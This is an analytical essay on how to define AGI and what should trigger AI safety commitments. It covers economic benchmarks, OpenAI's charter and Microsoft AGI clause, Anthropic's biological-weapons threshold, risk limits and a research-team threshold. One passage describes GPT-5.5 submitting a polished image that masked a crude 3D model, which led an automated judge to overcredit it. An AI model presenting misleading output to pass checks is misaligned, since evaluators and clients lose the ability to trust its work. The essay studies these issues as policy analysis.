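
Jensen Huang first announced AGI in March 2026, relying on a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked how long it would be before AI could "start, grow, and run" a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and himself called this definition ridiculous, according to the transcript in *Nvidia CEO declares we've achieved AGI*. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

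Huang's explanation made the test much easier. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood transcribed, he pointed out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but hadn't said forever, so an AI agent might create an app that a few billion people each paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. Two billion users would bring in a billion dollars in revenue, but Fridman had asked what the company would be worth, and a company about to lose all its customers might be worth very little. Huang also put the chance of AI agents building Nvidia at zero, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'*.

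Even this short-lived app was hypothetical. An economic test is appealing because people can check whether it has been met, and Huang lost that advantage by declaring AGI based on something that might happen. A real hit would also be weak evidence about the typical agent, because if a million agents each released an app, one could succeed by luck.

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, chose particular achievements instead of a sum of money. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by that date:

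1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write a book of Pulitzer Prize calibre.
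8. Write a screenplay of Oscar calibre.
9. Make a scientific discovery of Nobel Prize calibre.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Only seven of the tasks can be done without producing a book, screenplay or discovery of prize calibre. A system must complete eight to pass, so it has to produce at least one. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that hardly any people can do this and that success would therefore show much more than AGI. The objection is fair if AGI means matching an ordinary adult, but less so if it means outperforming people at most valuable work.

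Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI reaches eight, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead. In January 2025, long before Astra, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Unlike OpenAI's definition, the bet has a deadline and a panel of judges to settle the result.

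### Two measurements of economically valuable work

OpenAI has built its own test of economically valuable work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation that meets international standards.

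Experts in the same occupation grade a subset of 220 tasks. They see the request and two or more pieces of finished work, which they rank without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The grading was not fully blind in the first round, because Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

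In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. These figures include ties, which would not count under a definition that requires AGI to "outperform" people. One version of the earlier GPT-5.2 scored 71%, made up of 50% wins and 21% ties, so it did not beat professionals in most comparisons (Brand and Burnham, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI, 2026).

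Astra, the model that prompted Brockman's claim about AGI, did not obviously improve on its predecessor at this kind of work. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested it on an adaptation of GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI designed to represent the economy. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would lose about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. It took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have done less work on each one.

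*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that clients had paid for, mostly collected from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

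At launch the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so the result depends on whether one counts projects or money. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

New results followed in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported a score of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was based on 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Center, a nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, improved the test conditions. The first systems had an hour per project, while the new ones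 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore reflects the better set-up, though Fable 5 still scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8.

### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. GPT-5.5 passed 84.9% of the comparisons on GDPval but only 6.3% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The tests differ mainly in the work they contain.

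| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly completed earlier for clients |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, images and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in 2025 launch paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Leading score in 2026 results above | 84.9% | 15.8% |

The type of output probably explains most of the gap. AI models handle text better than video or 3D design, and Brand and Burnham note that the index leans toward multimedia because evaluators have to judge the results by looking or listening. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, for example, because evaluators could not easily check it on a web page. Such exclusions may make AI look worse at freelance work than it is.

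Project length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the index. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly.

Even a perfect score on both tests would not show that AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Both exclude physical work and jobs that require talking to clients or colleagues, so neither covers most of the economy. Both also provide the information needed for the task, while real employees often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions and removed some of this help, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to change how people work, with more time spent delegating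 and checking, but not to replace whole professions.

### Adoption, prices and danger

A test based on jobs or income can also come too late. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. They call adoption and growth figures "lagging indicators" and offer GDPval as a way to measure AI's ability before it spreads through the economy.

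Their own calculations show one reason for the delay. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than a professional, but someone had to spend an average of 109 minutes checking each result, and redo the work if it wasn't good enough. With one attempt per task, a professional using GPT-5 would finish only 1.12 times faster than without AI. If checking took as long with GPT-5.5, its higher score would raise this to about 2.3 times. An employer might therefore benefit little from a model that was already very good at the tasks, but a lot from a somewhat better one.

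Income is even harder to interpret. Suppose that a translation system handles 10 million documents a year at $10 each and earns $100 million. A rival then forces the price down to $1, and customers order twice as many translations, so the system does twice as much work but earns only $20 million. It would then be further from AGI under a profit test, such as the $100 billion figure that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on.

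Something similar may be happening on Upwork. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income per contract fell 13%, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Upwork also acknowledged that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less. If a client who used to pay for a translation now asks a chatbot, AI does the work but the payment disappears. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both findings may be right because they cover different groups of projects, but neither measures how much work AI can do.

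A more serious problem with tying safety commitments to jobs or income is that they could take effect too late. Before Astra had any public customers, OpenAI tested it without the usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal who obtained such a model could do damage long before AI accounted for a noticeable share of wages.

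### Why observed work still matters

Supporters of economic definitions can reply that tests of ability have failed before. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the important question is now whether AI can "hold down a job" rather than whether it can think. Ernest Davis, in a contribution published by the OECD, shares Melanie Mitchell's doubts about using human exams to judge machines. He adds that new technology often changes the whole process of doing a job, so comparing a system with a human worker may be a poor way to predict how useful it will be.

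The Remote Labor Index shows how a score can mislead. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then credited GPT-5.5 with completing 17.9% of projects, almost three times the figure from human evaluators. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was crude and misshapen, which a client would have noticed on opening the file.

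Observing real work provides evidence that a test score does not, because employers lose money if they replace staff with a system that can't do the job. But keeping staff is weaker evidence that AI can't do a job than replacing them is that it can. If a company has used AI to run its accounts department without accountants for a year, it is hard to deny that AI can do the job. If the company still employs accountants, the system may be unable to replace them, or the managers may not have tried.

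A company could therefore make observed work sufficient but not necessary to trigger a commitment, and use tests to catch dangerous abilities earlier. The delay between a model gaining an ability and using it at work would also be shorter for some jobs than for others. AI research may be one of them, because the developer is also the employer and can put a new model to work before anyone outside the company has used it.

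## OpenAI's charter and its AGI clause with Microsoft

OpenAI has made two promises that depended on AGI. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. It also agreed with Microsoft, its largest early investor, that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change once AGI arrived. The companies repeatedly rewrote the Microsoft clause and then removed AGI from its main terms, but the charter's promise has kept its original wording.

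### The 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI*, OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The deal would not cover AGI itself. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had attained AGI.

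If OpenAI's own board had decided that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would therefore have lost the most valuable technology OpenAI ever built. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause also supported OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity. That would be harder if an investor already held the commercial rights to AGI.

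OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract defined it differently, but that definition became public only when the 36-page document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract repeated the charter's definition but changed "systems" to "a system", so a collection of specialised programs would not have counted.

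A system that had expert knowledge of twenty sciences but could not do physical work would have been AGI according to the announcement, but possibly not according to the contract.

### The $100 billion test

The companies added a financial test in 2023. The Information revealed it in December 2024, in a report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

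The figure came from OpenAI's structure, which capped how much its investors could earn. The cap was so high that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted in 2019 that it was "terribly constraining", according to emails published by GeekWire. Tying AGI to the cap meant Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

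The phrase "only when" makes $100 billion in profit a requirement for AGI, but not necessarily the only one. The Decoder described the profit test as an addition to the definition based on work. On that reading, a chatbot that earned $100 billion from advertising would not have been AGI unless it also outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

This test was harder to check than its use of a sum of money suggests, because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI did not expect to make its first annual profit until 2029, so any earlier claim to have passed the test would have relied on a forecast. The forecast would also have depended on competitors, since a price war can cut a system's income without changing what it can do.

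The test favoured Microsoft because it delayed when OpenAI could withdraw its technology. Accounts differ on how much access Microsoft could still lose. One source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, reported that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. GeekWire's account is more convincing because it explains why Microsoft fought over the clause in 2025.

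### The expert panel

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025 and needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its 2019 investment made up 85% of the money from limited partners and gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year.

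The negotiations became bitter, partly because the companies could not agree on what AGI meant, according to a Slashdot summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The agreement of 28 October 2025 took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

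A yes from the panel would thus have favoured OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. Siegler's *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence* put Microsoft's share of revenue at 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion, the panel's answer would have been worth over $4 billion a year. But Microsoft could no longer lose everything, because its licence for models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies had largely abandoned the original aim of keeping AGI from Microsoft.

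An independent panel is a sensible way to handle a dispute when both sides have billions of dollars at stake. However, the companies did not disclose who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Their published terms also gave the panel a role only after OpenAI had declared AGI. This did little harm in a commercial deal, since OpenAI stood to benefit from a declaration. In a safety commitment it would be a serious flaw, because a developer could avoid its obligations by never declaring AGI.

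The arrangement was still in place on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. The statement did not include the definition.

### What ended in April 2026

The companies changed the terms two months later, on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) summarised the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft published the same text. The summary does not mention AGI.

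| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap |
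| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Subject to computing limits before a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| Deciding whether AGI had arrived | OpenAI declared it and the panel verified it | Not mentioned |

The April text makes clear that money and exclusivity no longer depend on AGI, but it is less clear about the panel. Field reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that the panel had been eliminated along with the clause. Willison also thought the clause was dead, but added "as far as I can tell". His caution was reasonable, because the announcement is only a 242-word summary and omits the research methods, which the panel's verdict could still have affected under the October terms.

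Brockman said at the Astra briefing in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger, which is the best evidence about the panel's status. If he was right, the panel can no longer make any decision that would change Microsoft's rights. Because this was only a spoken answer at a press briefing, the panel could conceivably survive in an unpublished provision. But the claim that it is still in force relies on the October terms, and neither company's April announcement supports it.

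Both companies gained from the change. Microsoft had threatened to sue over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, but OpenAI could now sell its models through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a finding of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to it early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that only 129 days passed between the new terms and that briefing, and suggests reading the two dates together. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped the clause so that it could announce AGI. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI a lot of money, so dropping the clause removed a reason to declare AGI. It also removed the risk that a panel would publicly contradict the company.

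### The promise to stop competing

Separately from its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI commits in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The commitment reflects a fear that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

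This condition has an important advantage over the Microsoft clause, because it could apply while AGI was still two years away and there was time to act. But it requires a forecast, and the charter does not specify who should make it or how. The forecast also depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose OpenAI's analysts thought a rival had a 70% chance of building AI that outperformed people at most desk work within two years, but only a 15% chance if physical work counted too. OpenAI would have to help the rival if the charter's definition covered only desk work, but could keep competing if it also covered physical work.

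OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was sufficiently safety-conscious. The requirement is reasonable because helping a reckless developer finish first could be worse than racing it. But as a competitor, OpenAI would have a strong financial interest in finding fault.

The words "before we do" create another difficulty. If OpenAI adopted Brockman's personal view that it has already reached AGI, no rival could get there first and the promise could no longer apply. If OpenAI rejected his view but thought AGI was close, it would need to explain why none of its rivals was close too. Goldstuck reported in *AI is now superior to humans* that when Astra came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its Intelligence Index and gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 66. Amodei's January forecast of powerful AI within one to two years gave no probability and used his own definition, so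 it does not show that Anthropic meets the charter's condition, but it is reason enough to ask whether Anthropic does.

### The promise today

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The promise survived the October 2025 restructuring, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain and 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware gained rights to regular meetings with OpenAI's nonprofit board and senior staff. They could ask about the promise at those meetings, but they would have no agreed test for whether its condition had been met.

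OpenAI has meanwhile begun to emphasise a different document. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles on 26 April, the day before the new Microsoft terms. In June, the *OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's work as guided by these principles. None of the five repeats the promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. He sets no condition for when this should happen, and companies can collaborate on safety while continuing to compete.

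Altman did not withdraw the charter's promise to assist a rival, so it formally still stands. He also committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. By that standard, the company should say so if it no longer considers itself bound by the promise.

OpenAI does not appear to have said anything since September about applying the promise. At Astra's launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had to be willing to slow down if it was not confident in safety, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Later that month, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The statement and the pause both concern OpenAI's own pace of development, not helping a competitor.

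OpenAI's essay on capability thresholds, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, comes closer to contradicting the charter. It argues that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common safety standards. The aim is similar to the charter's, since shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Such standards may also be more practical when several developers have models of similar strength. But they require rivals to cooperate, whereas OpenAI could stop competing on its own.

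It is not clear who at OpenAI would make that decision. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics published in November 2026. Those nine would have to weigh the charter's promise against the interests of investors who expect the company to win customers from the rival it would help.

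### Who benefits from a yes

The Microsoft clause and the charter's promise give OpenAI opposite incentives. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI under the clause, so it risked declaring AGI too early. Microsoft had a strong incentive to prevent this and could use its contract and veto as leverage. Under the charter, OpenAI would lose by admitting that a rival was close to AGI, so it may never do so, and no rival has a contract that entitles it to OpenAI's help.

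The clause's history is therefore poor evidence of how companies behave when their own safety promises become expensive to keep. It also provides little evidence of whether expert panels can judge AGI, because OpenAI never formally declared AGI and the panel never had to rule.

The clause is evidence of what happens to a vague condition once money depends on it. Microsoft accepted the clause in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. The companies later added a profit figure, then a panel, and finally replaced AGI with fixed dates for the payments and the licence. Dates work well in a commercial contract because both sides mainly need to know when their rights end. They would not work for a safety commitment, because a dangerous ability could appear years before the date. A company that drops the word AGI from a safety commitment still needs a condition based on what AI can do.

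Replacing the term "AGI" is not enough to make the trigger for a safety commitment clear. Altman and Pachocki want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI tied a safety commitment to that goal, it could wait to see what its system could do before deciding whether the system met the definition.

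## Functional tests, capability thresholds and the case for research teams

A safety commitment can depend on what AI does at work, on what tests show it can do, or on an estimate of how much danger it adds. A company reaches the research-team threshold when AI can do the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up. The case for this threshold begins with the weaknesses of AGI as a signal.

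### Why a declaration of AGI gives nobody much to act on

In May 2025, after some commentators called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI is not "actionable", because it would give businesses, governments and safety teams no reason to act differently. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre where both are affiliates, says they expect "long-term diffusion, not sudden breakthroughs".

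Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be harder to recognize and its effects to be slower. People could not agree on whether o3 qualified, and even a far better system would spread through the economy as gradually as electricity and computers did.

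Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can stay in control at any level of capability.

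The argument works better for the economy than for safety, because criminals can misuse a model long before most employers adopt it. Developers can also limit a model's power only while they control it, and a thief can connect a stolen copy to anything. Specific abilities can therefore give a developer good reason to act, even if a declaration of AGI does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself. They doubt that it would produce an explosion of progress but accept that they could be wrong, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, because AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement. Their argument is close to the case for a research-team threshold, although they think the danger is overstated.

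*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps for researchers that talk of AGI makes worse. In the "illusion of consensus", people who use the same word wrongly assume they have the same aim. In "generality debt", researchers use the promise of a general system to put off decisions about what it is for. The paper lists at least eight meanings of "general", including handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and surprising people. Vague goals also make claims hard to refute, which would be a serious defect in a condition that triggers a safety commitment.

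They recommend setting several specific goals and having a wider range of people choose them. Their advice is about research, but it also applies to safety commitments. The need for specific goals supports replacing AGI with a named kind of work as the trigger, while the need for several is a reason against making the work of research teams the only trigger.

### Five points of comparison

A functional test and a capability threshold have different weaknesses, which the table below sets out.

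| | Functional test | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| When it can take effect | Once people use the system for the work | Before release, if the tests are good enough |
| What an outsider needs to check it | The company's records of its own work | Access to the model and the tests |
| How a company could avoid it | Keep a person nominally in charge | Test the model weakly or reword the threshold |
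| How closely it tracks harm | Closely, if the work itself is dangerous | Only as closely as the tests resemble the danger |
| New tools around the model | Included once staff use them | Missed until someone tests again |

The main attraction of a capability threshold is that it can trigger protections before customers use a system. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections already in place. A functional test can be met only after somebody has used the system. Even in AI research, where developers can use their own models immediately, a model might speed up the work for months before the effect is visible in the results.

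Outsiders have trouble checking either kind of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also needed answers to more than two dozen questions. A capability threshold is still easier to check than a company's past research, which can't be repeated, because a reviewer with access to the model can run the test again.

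A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold can put little effort into elicitation, for instance by giving the model few attempts and no tools. It can also change the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's new wording on novel biological weapons covered only AI that substitutes for scarce human experts, which left out other ways AI could help make such weapons. He did not make this complaint about the new wording on AI research.

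A functional test of whether AI has replaced researchers is just as easy to avoid, since a company can assign a person to every project and call the AI an assistant. A test of the pace of work is harder to cheat, because the company wants faster research and would have to either hide the improvement in its products or give up the benefit.

Functional tests usually measure something closer to the harm itself. Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. A study of real people attempting a task captures some of these factors, while a written exam captures almost none. The advantage is smaller for AI research, which does not hurt anyone directly but matters because of what it makes possible later.

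New tools are a particular problem for capability thresholds. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness, so the same model would have been below a threshold of 80% with one harness and above it with the other. A developer would have to specify the tools in advance and test again whenever better ones appeared. A functional test includes whatever tools the staff use, but these may be worse than the tools of an attacker who has spent months building software around a stolen model.

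### Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold

The best-documented case of an unresolved capability threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model could seriously help people of modest skill make such weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below that level.

Anthropic applied the second rule when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the protections, but it had not determined whether Opus 4 did. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out". The company added classifiers (programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content) and more than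 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

Nine months later, the question was still open. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Epoch AI also does not consider such tests strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding the protections.

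Anthropic had also supported a randomised trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants received goals but no instructions. In the main sequence of tasks, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

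Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to establish that AI did not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more people with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

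The participants may not have got the most out of the models either. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or applying it to models with better tools. The trial ended in August 2025, and more powerful models were available by the time the paper appeared the following February, as Anthropic pointed out.

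A larger trial might not have settled the matter because, as Hong and colleagues note, the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. If the true figure were exactly 1.4, one evaluator could call it minor and another could call it a 40% increase in the number of people able to do dangerous work.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said it was still uncertain. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having the abilities relevant to known weapons. This was a decision about precautions and does not prove that a novice could succeed. According to WDBO, Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous biology, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

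The threshold led Anthropic to take precautions because its policy specified what to do when the evidence was unclear. Under a rule that required proof of high risk, the company could still have been waiting to act in 2026. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching the threshold would help convince governments and rival developers to act, but found that its own doubts about the evidence made for "a weak external case".

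### Setting a limit on risk instead

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers a more direct approach, in which a company or regulator states how much risk it will accept. Other industries already do this. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

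This kind of limit is set on the harm itself, so it applies whether or not the AI is general. A company can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which makes it easier to see whether it is strict about one and lax about the other. And because the company sets the limit before it sees a risk estimate, it cannot decide afterward that the estimated risk is acceptable.

Even a randomised trial can give an estimate too imprecise for a regulator to judge whether a model is within a risk limit. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain biological attack is 100 in a million without AI, and a regulator allows a model to add at most 50 in a million. Suppose also that the chance of an attack rises in proportion to a novice's success in the laboratory, which is a crude assumption. The trial's central estimate is that the model multiplies success by 1.42, which would add 42 in a million,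 so the model would pass. At the top of the range, 2.62, it would add 162 in a million, more than three times the limit. At the bottom, 0.74, it would make an attack less likely.

The starting point of 100 in a million is also open to dispute, because it could describe a world without AI or one that already contains rival models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in it, each could use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

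They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, and rely on those thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. A company would first choose a limit, then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and work out what level of capability would exceed the limit. In the example, a model reaches that level when novices succeed 1.5 times as often as before. This would have provided the number that the threshold lacked, and researchers could have planned a trial large enough to test it, though it would not have resolved Anthropic's uncertainty.

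Anthropic now publishes an overall judgment of risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's document, notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use limits stated in words. A word such as "low" can summarise a long analysis, but readers cannot tell from it how much further the risk would have to rise before the company stopped.

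### The argument from research teams

Weapons thresholds each deal with one danger. The argument for a research-team threshold is that one ability affects all the others. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that does AI research speeds up the improvement of AI, including its own successors.
2. Faster improvement brings every other dangerous ability sooner.
3. Developers need time to prepare safeguards against those abilities.
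4. Developers should therefore act when AI can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, whether or not the AI is general.

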